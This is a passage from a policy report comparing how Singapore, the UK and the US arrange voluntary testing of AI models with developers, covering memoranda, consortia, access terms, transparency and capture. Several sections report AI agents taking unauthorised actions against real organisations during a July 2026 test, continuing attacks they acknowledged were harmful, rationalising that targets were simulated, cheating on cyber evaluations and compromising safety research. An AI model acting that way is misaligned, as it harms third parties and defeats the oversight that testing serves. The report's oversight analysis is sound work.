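Google's agreement is easier to explain because it is with a different body, MDDI, and covers research and public services, which are outside the Foundation's remit. A vote on a testing roadmap would not have helped Google put its AI into Singapore's public services. The agreement also succeeds a 2022 agreement that predates the Foundation.

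Microsoft's agreement overlaps far more with its membership. Microsoft already works with IMDA on testing tools through the Foundation, yet the two signed a separate memorandum to build evaluation methods, tools and benchmarks. One likely reason is confidentiality, since the Governing Committee includes Google and AWS, and Microsoft would be unwise to discuss weaknesses in its unreleased models in front of them. Another likely reason is that the memorandum brings in Singapore AISI and other government agencies, which have no seats on the committee. The two sides may also have wanted an announcement, since Microsoft's continued membership would not have made the news.

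Foundation membership seems to give a company a say in shared, public tools, while the memoranda cover matters that a company and the government prefer to settle between themselves, such as investment, government use of the company's products and the terms on which testers might see its models. A company doesn't seem to need membership to reach an agreement on any of these matters. Anthropic agreed to exchanges on testing without joining the foundation, and Google has a vote in the foundation but no publicly announced testing commitment.

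The split also affects what outsiders can see. Under the Foundation's charter, code that a company contributes must have an open licence, but that rule doesn't automatically cover a benchmark that IMDA and Microsoft build under their own agreement. They could release it through Moonshot, and IMDA's record suggests that they might. They could also share it only with selected partners, since the memorandum lets them pass information to others "where appropriate". If more of the interesting work moves into such agreements, the Foundation could stay as open as it is today but cover less of what Singapore and the companies do together.

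### Stronger safeguards under study

The Foundation's tests and the four memoranda are voluntary, and MDDI has been cautious about replacing them with binding rules. In February 2026 an MP asked how it would audit AI models available in Singapore, and MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards were still developing. In July MDDI (2026) told another MP that the case for regulation depended on how people used a technology, what harm it might cause and whether existing measures worked. Many laws already apply to AI. An employer that uses AI to choose staff, for example, will have to comply with the Workplace Fairness Act.

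Ministers spoke more firmly in the autumn, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, wrote on 17 September that AI would in time need something like the safety regime for civil aviation, with its thousands of standards and regulations. She cited AI Verify and Singapore AISI among the country's efforts so far (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). On 2 October she called for several layers of defence, including human oversight and clear limits on AI (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). Four days later she told Parliament that the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

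Singapore would have to go much further to match aviation regulation. An airline doesn't choose its own pass mark for an engine inspection, and an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe plane. IMDA's Starter Kit lets companies set their own thresholds, and nothing in the Sandbox's rules or the public details of the memoranda would stop a company from selling a model that did badly in testing.

Incident reporting is another gap. OpenAI discovered in August that one of its agents had breached an Australian government system in June, and alerted the authorities only weeks later. Alex Yam, an MP, asked whether developers had to notify Singapore promptly of such incidents. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility but couldn't wait for others to report an attack, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others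 to tell us* (2026). He said the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules. A week later Anthropic promised to share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the company to judge the timing.

On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for AI agents (AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026)). No bill or timetable seems to have followed. Meanwhile, voluntary guidance may matter more than it appears to, because MDDI said in July that sector guidelines that aren't compulsory at first can inform later policy. If IMDA's Starter Kits became the basis for binding rules, the companies that commented on the voluntary versions would already have helped to shape those rules.

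## The United Kingdom's agreements with individual developers

Britain has had access to some of the most capable models before their release, something Singapore did not get from Anthropic in October 2026. UK AISI began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24. It has no corporate members and deals with each developer separately, and any of them can stop cooperating.

### Access by consent

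The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) appears to have no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a regulator, and it calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". When Anthropic launched a major model in September 2026 without giving it to the institute first, the government's public reply mentioned no penalty.

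Some members of parliament want tougher rules. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill that month to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). But it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

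Taxpayers fund the institute, but companies have put money into one of its grant programmes. OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which pays for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, and Microsoft added an unspecified sum, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the £27 million total. The money supports 60 projects in eight countries and does not seem to pay for the institute's own tests, so OpenAI could not cut the testing budget by withdrawing its share. A withdrawal could still embarrass the institute and reduce the next round of grants.

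### What the four agreements cover

DSIT has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and most of their text is about economic growth, science and public services.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the institute in one sentence. The two sides will continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work to reduce those risks.

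The commitments are even looser in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Cooperation on security "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. OpenAI may also help the government use AI in justice, defence and education, and may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. OpenAI's description of these as "non-binding commitments to explore" is fair.

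Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) mentions access to models. Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not define "priority" or mention access before release, so the institute could get access before every other outside researcher but still not see a model until the day it launches.

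Google DeepMind has a second memorandum, directly with the institute, on research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write on the company's behalf that it will share its proprietary models, data and ideas. The institute's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions data and ideas but not models. The memorandum's text doesn't seem to be public, so it's hard to know whether the difference matters.

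Microsoft and the UK AISI also describe their agreement differently. Microsoft announced its agreements with the British and American testing bodies together in May 2026, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* includes collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models. The UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is much shorter. It covers research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations, but doesn't mention testing Microsoft's models.

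| Company and date | What is public | Model access | Safeguard testing | Confidentiality | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Full text | No terms | General aim of reducing risks | No terms | No terms |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text | No terms | Possible joint work on developing safeguards | No terms | No terms |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text of the DSIT memorandum, summaries of the research one | "Priority technical access" | No specific terms | Data protection rules only | Joint publications under the research memorandum |
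| Microsoft, May 2026 | Announcements only | Testing of its models, according to Microsoft | Research on how well safeguards work | Unknown | Microsoft plans to share what it learns |

Much of the institute's most detailed published work is about Anthropic's models, although a reader with only this table would expect it to know Google's models best and Anthropic's hardly at all.

### The terms beneath the memoranda

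The institute evidently gets more from developers than they promised in the memoranda. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute said in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can also switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Its researchers have also read several models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

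None of this is in the published memoranda. A company would be reckless to allow it without written terms on security and confidentiality, so separate agreements with the institute almost certainly exist. All three memoranda permit such agreements because they are "without prejudice" to binding ones.

The unpublished terms matter more for the testers' independence than the published ones. They presumably set how long testers have access to a model and who can see the findings. They may also determine whether the company can comment on a draft report, remove parts of it or block it.

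Testers can easily disclose such terms, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state near the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but didn't alter their conclusions. UK AISI doesn't seem to have published a general statement of what its partners can veto.

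### From an unreleased model to a published report

A 2025 evaluation gives an idea of how much of the process outsiders can see. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute an unfinished, pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute tested it and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, for misalignment, which means acting against the intentions of the people who built or use the system. Testers put the models in simulated situations where they could misbehave. The institute explained that this is harder than testing what a model is able to do, because testers have to find out whether the model would actually misbehave.

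A summary became public on 26 November 2025, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a technical report covering four models, followed on 1 April 2026. The public can judge the institute's methods much better than its influence, because it isn't clear how many days the institute had with the snapshot, what it told Anthropic before the launch or whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

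Developers publish some of the institute's findings instead. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, includes an unflattering result from the institute. Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but when a result appears only in a company's document, the company chooses the wording and the context.

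The institute publishes a lot under its own name and identifies the models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before deployment. In 2026, it published results on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. In July of that year, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

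These reports may not cover every model the institute has tested. If it found something alarming in a model and told only the developer, readers of its website would not know. The institute can have good reasons to withhold findings, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. A list of tested models, with dates, would carry little of that risk and would show how often the institute decides not to publish.

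### The July test

The fullest example of what the institute can disclose about a partner's product came after a test went badly wrong in July 2026. To compare two simulated computer networks, the institute had seven models attempt a security challenge on them, 122 times in all. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

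In ten of the runs, models had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious case involved Mythos 5 and an open-source software project unrelated to the test. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute disclosed the incident a week after discovering it and named the models. It also acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, that some of the instructions were faulty, and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. Anthropic responded that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*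 (2026).

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published a longer investigation, after sharing and discussing their findings. They had agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted records of the test, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. The institute said it was also giving METR the records for an independent review.

The institute's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that in simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often continued an attack even though it said, when the researchers asked separately, that the attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, more often than any other model in the comparison. Six of the seven models in one experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked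 in situations where they said that attacking would cause harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even though a developer could dismiss it on the grounds that the model recognised the simulation. This is partly because some models also mistake real situations for simulations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. But the company and the institute differ on why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised a test. The institute declined to endorse Anthropic's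 explanation, which would reassure customers.

The incident shows that a body dependent on a company's goodwill can publish an unfavourable result, quote the model's private reasoning and disagree with the company in public. But it is an imperfect test of independence. Real people had seen the attempted attack, and the institute had to contact GitHub, the website where it took place, so keeping quiet would have been difficult. An ordinary bad result on an unreleased model would be much easier to withhold.

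The institute's next critical finding is better evidence. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Because the attacks were simulated, there were no outside victims to force a disclosure. OpenAI also funded the Alignment Project, and the institute's access to new models was in doubt at the time. But Astra had been on the market for more than three weeks, and the finding did not oblige OpenAI to act on it.

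### The model the institute didn't get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

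Anthropic's decision came four weeks after the institute's embarrassing report on Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic gave no reason and did not connect the decision with the July findings. The timing still makes retaliation an obvious suspicion, and Carpenter and Moss's account of capture includes regulators who hold back for fear of it. OpenAI, which the institute's report had also embarrassed, let the institute test Astra before its release that same week.

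The US government is a likelier explanation. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access after a hold by the White House. By 23 October the institute had run Mythos 5.1 in its own experiments, with the cyber filters off and the full reasoning visible.

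Critics drew different lessons from the episode:

- Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory.
- Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.
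- Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the Astra test. That was true, but it didn't answer Newton-Rex, since OpenAI had volunteered Astra too. Parliament could adopt his remedy and make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could launch elsewhere, and a British law could not override American export controls. Such a law would at least make a refusal public and costly. In September, the public learned of the refusal from a newspaper a week after the launch.

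### Conflicts of interest

DSIT has much the same conflict of interest as Singapore's MDDI, because it contains the institute and also seeks partnerships with the companies. The secretary of state for science signed the memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, the company will explore offering its Gemini models to government departments and will try to develop a version based on England's national curriculum.

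The Google memorandum has the best safeguard of the three agreements. It gives the company neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in competing for government contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurement. Each of the other two has a single vague line about procurement. None of the three addresses the conflict between promoting a company's products and testing them.

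Staff are another possible source of conflicts of interest, since some of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its employees are presumably subject to the ordinary civil service rules, which require officials to declare relevant outside interests and can delay or restrict a move to a company they have dealt with. It is less clear how the institute applies those rules to, for example, a researcher who still owns shares in OpenAI, or one who is testing Claude while applying for a job at Anthropic. If the institute published a policy on both, and a yearly count of staff who join from developers or leave for them, outsiders could better judge the risk of cultural capture.

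### Open tools without members

UK AISI has released free software since April 2024, starting with Inspect. Anyone can use Inspect to give a model tasks, let the model use tools and score the results. In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, which contains dozens of ready-made tests. It has since released software for isolating AI agents during tests and for analysing the records they leave, and in June 2026 it began publishing parts of the wider system behind its evaluations.

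UK AISI released Inspect as an open testing tool without a membership scheme or a committee of companies guiding its roadmap. Open testing tools therefore don't depend on corporate membership, although a large public budget helps because it lets UK AISI pay its own engineers. The AI Verify Foundation has relied on companies for some of its algorithms and expertise. Singapore, which signed a cooperation memorandum with the UK in November 2024, can use Inspect on the same terms as everyone else.

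## The United States: developer agreements and a membership consortium

In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all signed testing agreements with CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also runs a consortium of about 190 organisations, and all five companies belong to it. The agreements have let the government test models before release. It is much harder to find out what the consortium has done.

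### Five developers and no public text

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. These were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each provided for access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

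On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary in the new Trump administration, announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would still test for dangers, focusing on "demonstrable" ones. It would also compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, help secure American dominance of international AI standards and serve as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

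The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail about access than any of Britain's published memoranda. CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain the information needed to make one. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

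The texts of the agreements don't seem to be public. NIST hasn't explained how long testers have access to a model, who may read their findings or whether a company can block a report. It described the Microsoft, Google and xAI agreements together, so it's unclear how their terms differ.

CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk identified as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders don't have the text of either version, so they can only compare the two announcements. NIST's focus in 2024 was safety research and feedback to companies, but in 2026 it talked about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and understanding the international AI competition, and didn't mention the British institute.

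A developer's response to a bad result also appears to be voluntary. No announced term lets CAISI delay a launch or order a repair, although the US government has other ways to stop a launch, as it showed in June 2026 with its export controls on two Anthropic models.

### What CAISI has published

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released. NIST didn't list the evaluations, so readers can't tell how many led to a public report or how many of the tested models did badly.

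Two of the public reports cover joint evaluations with the British institute in late 2024, before CAISI took its current name. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

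These numbers are useful to a business choosing a model. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without permission, whereas it can test an unreleased OpenAI model only as long as OpenAI allows it. A testing body in that position can be bluntest about the companies whose cooperation it needs least, and CAISI's mission also gave it a reason to criticize DeepSeek. The American companies had good reason to be pleased with the report. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a harsh report on DeepSeek is weak evidence that CAISI would publish an equally harsh one on a partner.

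The reports then stopped, and by August 2026 Congress was asking why. One possible reason is that the small office lacked stable leadership and had nobody willing to sign off a controversial report. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, ABC News reported. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

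Secrecy may also explain the halt. Lutnick's 2025 statement gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also allow classified testing, and the results of classified tests are unlikely to appear on a website. The informal reporting line to the White House is a weaker explanation, because ABC News described the request to staff as recent in November, about three months after Congress had started asking questions.

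### The consortium's missing record

NIST invited organisations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023. It reported receiving more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January, and launched the consortium in February 2024 with over 200 members. Any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute could apply. Each organisation that NIST chose signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard federal contract for joint research. Some members were provisional at first, including Stability AI and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation.

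The original consortium grew to more than 280 members and had working groups on generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST says the purpose is to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, and the agency published guidance on generative AI in 2024. But outsiders have difficulty tracing any document to the members' work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

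On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. NIST kept the work on measurement but added innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. There are now six task groups:

- One will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI, which NIST will hand to the private bodies that set standards.
- One will support a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in an existing NIST programme.
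- One will identify gaps in the science of evaluation.
- One will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information.
- One will write templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- One, on chemical and biological security, restarts a group from the old consortium.

The zero drafts could matter most, because whoever writes the first version of a standard decides what others debate. AI model developers would therefore prefer that the first version use their wording rather than a critic's.

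In July, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said activities would "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests there had been a lull. NIST updated the member list and the joining terms on 20 October, but no results from the new task groups seem to be public yet.

### Who left and who joined

NIST's member lists from February 2024 and October 2026 allow a rough comparison. Sorting the members takes some judgement, and a few universities appear more than once because their departments or research foundations joined separately.

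| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 (52%) | 97 (51%) |
| Universities | 38 (17%) | 44 (23%) |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 46 (21%) | 30 (16%) |
| Trade and professional bodies | 20 (9%) | 17 (9%) |
| Government bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 224 | 190 |

By this count, companies' share of the membership has hardly changed, while universities' share has risen and non-profits' share has fallen. The list has about a third fewer members than the 280 or more that NIST once had.

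The AFL-CIO's institute is no longer a member of the consortium, and no other trade union has taken its place. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research group Data & Society, the civil rights centre of the Leadership Conference Education Fund and the Latino organisation UnidosUS have also gone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI remain, and the World Privacy Forum, Black in AI and the Future of Life Institute have joined. The consortium still includes critics of the industry, but fewer of them speak for workers or minorities.

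Some companies also left, including Bank of America, Pfizer and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. Three more defence contractors, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX, joined Northrop Grumman on the list, and xAI is also new. The leading developers among the original members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) all stayed.

NIST hasn't said why anyone left. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new direction, so some may have refused. Others may have closed, merged, lost interest in a consortium that wasn't doing much, or failed to return the paperwork. The shorter list alone doesn't show that NIST purged members.

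### No votes, and a script for members

Amazon (the parent of AWS), Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce belong to both the American consortium and the AI Verify Foundation. They have votes in the Foundation, but NIST gives them much less formal power.

| | AI Verify Foundation | NIST AI Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Members' votes | One for each of nine premier members | None in the published terms |
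| Who sets the programme | The Governing Committee sets the roadmap's direction, and IMDA owns the Foundation | NIST, following its own and the government's priorities |
| Ownership of the output | Code under an open licence | Terms in the research agreement, with a template for qualifying applicants |
| Civil society | Some general members, without votes | About 30 non-profits and think tanks, without votes |
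| What outsiders can see | Charter, code and members' names, but no minutes | Members' names and task groups, with the full list of activities for members only |

Under the formal rules, then, a company would find it easier to capture the Foundation's roadmap than NIST's. No bloc of companies can outvote NIST, and a civil rights group has the same formal standing as Google. But NIST asks members for expertise, models, data, infrastructure and meeting space, and a large developer like Google has far more of these, and more engineers to send, than the National Fair Housing Alliance does. The published terms mention no membership fee, so members probably gain influence through the work they contribute.

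The Foundation shares its output more openly than the American consortium because it uses an open licence. The consortium may well publish its zero drafts, since standards bodies will need to see them, but NIST hasn't promised to release everything that members make. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST will also decide who takes part in any national-security research, which will happen in separate groups.

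NIST has also become less open about the consortium itself. It originally promised that the work would "be open and transparent and provide a hub" for building a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". On the current joining page, NIST has kept most of that sentence but removed "be open and transparent" and replaced "trustworthy and responsible AI" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

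The amended agreement limits what members can say publicly about the consortium to a short approved statement. They can also repost NIST's announcements, but they must send op-eds to NIST for clearance. The agency has threatened "appropriate action" against anyone who goes further.

A rule of this kind has a respectable purpose. The approved statement makes clear that NIST doesn't evaluate or endorse commercial products, and without it some members would certainly use the consortium's name in their advertising. Resaro's use of its premier membership in Singapore shows the temptation. But a ban on advertising would have been enough to prevent this. As written, the rule would also stop a privacy group from telling reporters that companies had weakened a draft standard, so including critics in the consortium does little for transparency.

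### Political direction or capture?

The Trump administration changed CAISI's name, mission and agreements, and later the consortium's, while the main companies stayed. Observers disagreed about how much the first of these changes meant. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

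CAISI kept its first two partners, added three more and continued to look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which supports MacKenzie's view. The published goals support Carvao's view, as does the shift in the consortium's wording from "responsible" AI to the adoption of American products.

Most of this looks like political direction. A new government with different views announced the changes openly, and officials carried them out. NIST's (2026) formal notice about the consortium cites a January 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan as its authority. A company that had captured CAISI would hardly have wanted it to lose two directors in four months, and $10 million a year would be a small gain.

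There is some support for the case for capture, however. The new mission suits the companies, above all the promise to defend them against foreign regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that a reimagined AI Safety Institute could give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government. Less than three months later, Lutnick made CAISI the industry's primary point of contact. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows a motive, a request and a matching result, but not that the request caused the result. An administration this hostile to regulation might have done the same without being asked.

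No law defines CAISI's job, so it is also difficult to say what public interest it has abandoned, and Carpenter's suggestion of looking to statutes doesn't help much. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would put the centre into law, and a House committee advanced it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute that listed CAISI's duties, including a duty to publish, would make it harder to change the centre later by press release.

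Until then, political direction and capture aren't really alternatives. Lutnick redirected the institute with a single statement, so a company that wants something from CAISI has little need to lobby its scientists. It can go to the commerce secretary or the White House, where conversations leave even less of a public record than consortium meetings do.

### The accord and the missing monitor

The companies had that kind of access on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with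 AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing".

A White House task force then took charge of the details. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

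Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters story also published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports a January date for board reviews.

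The sequence is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check compliance with. A company will have to choose an auditor without knowing exactly what the job involves, and the auditor could end up helping its client interpret the standards. The companies will presumably also pay the auditors, who will then have the same reason to be lenient as testers in Singapore's Sandbox. No public rule seems to cover who qualifies as an auditor, whether anyone outside the company will see the findings, or what happens if a company misses a deadline.

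CAISI has no announced role in this. According to ABC News, the administration still hadn't explained in November how it would monitor the companies' promises. The December deadlines don't seem to have changed that. CAISI's staff may be advising informally through their new White House contacts, but nobody has said so.

CAISI's agreements also don't match the accord's signatories well. It has announced agreements covering four of the six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. It should therefore already know those companies' models. It has announced none with the other two, Meta and Nvidia, but has one with Microsoft, which isn't a signatory.

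The consortium fits better, at least in theory. All six companies are members, as are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, PwC and METR, any of which might want the auditing work. If the zero drafts on testing became the basis for the audits, the companies and their possible auditors would have helped write the test.

CAISI could hardly audit six of the world's largest AI developers on its current budget. It would cost much less to check that the auditors are competent and don't depend too heavily on the companies that hire them. The AI Verify Foundation has at least started checking competence through its accreditation programme.

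## Does membership bring transparency or capture? The cases compared

UK AISI and CAISI deal with developers one at a time and get much closer access to AI models than the two membership bodies do. The membership bodies are better at showing who takes part.

| | Who decides? | Who pays? | What access do testers get? | What is public? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Foundation | Eight companies and IMDA vote on the roadmap's direction, and IMDA owns the Foundation | Probably IMDA for the most part, while deployers pay their own testers | Applications, with the deployer's consent | Members, charter and code, but not minutes or most scores | Nothing automatic |
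| Singapore's memoranda | The government and each company together | No testing budget announced | Technical exchanges, with no announced access before release | Press releases, but not the texts | Nothing announced |
| UK AISI | The institute chooses the tests, and the developer chooses whether to give access | Taxpayers, with some company money in one grant programme | Unreleased models, sometimes without filters | Three memoranda, open tools and many named results, but not the detailed terms | The developer decides |
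| CAISI | CAISI, under political direction | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards | Partners' names and a few reports, which had stopped by August 2026 | The developer decides, unless another part of the government steps in |
| NIST AI Consortium | NIST | NIST, with members contributing staff and resources | None announced, since it mainly works on standards and guidance | Members' names and task groups, but little record of its work | Not applicable |

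None of the five arrangements seems to let testers make a company fix a fault or delay a launch. Having members makes less difference to openness than one might expect. The Foundation and NIST's consortium both have members, but the Foundation gives its code away, while NIST requires consortium members to clear their op-eds with it. UK AISI has no members, yet it seems to have published more unflattering findings about its partners' products than any of the others.

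### What the names and rules reveal

A public list of members is useful. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, leaves much of the technical detail to standards that private bodies write. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission has approved the standards, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

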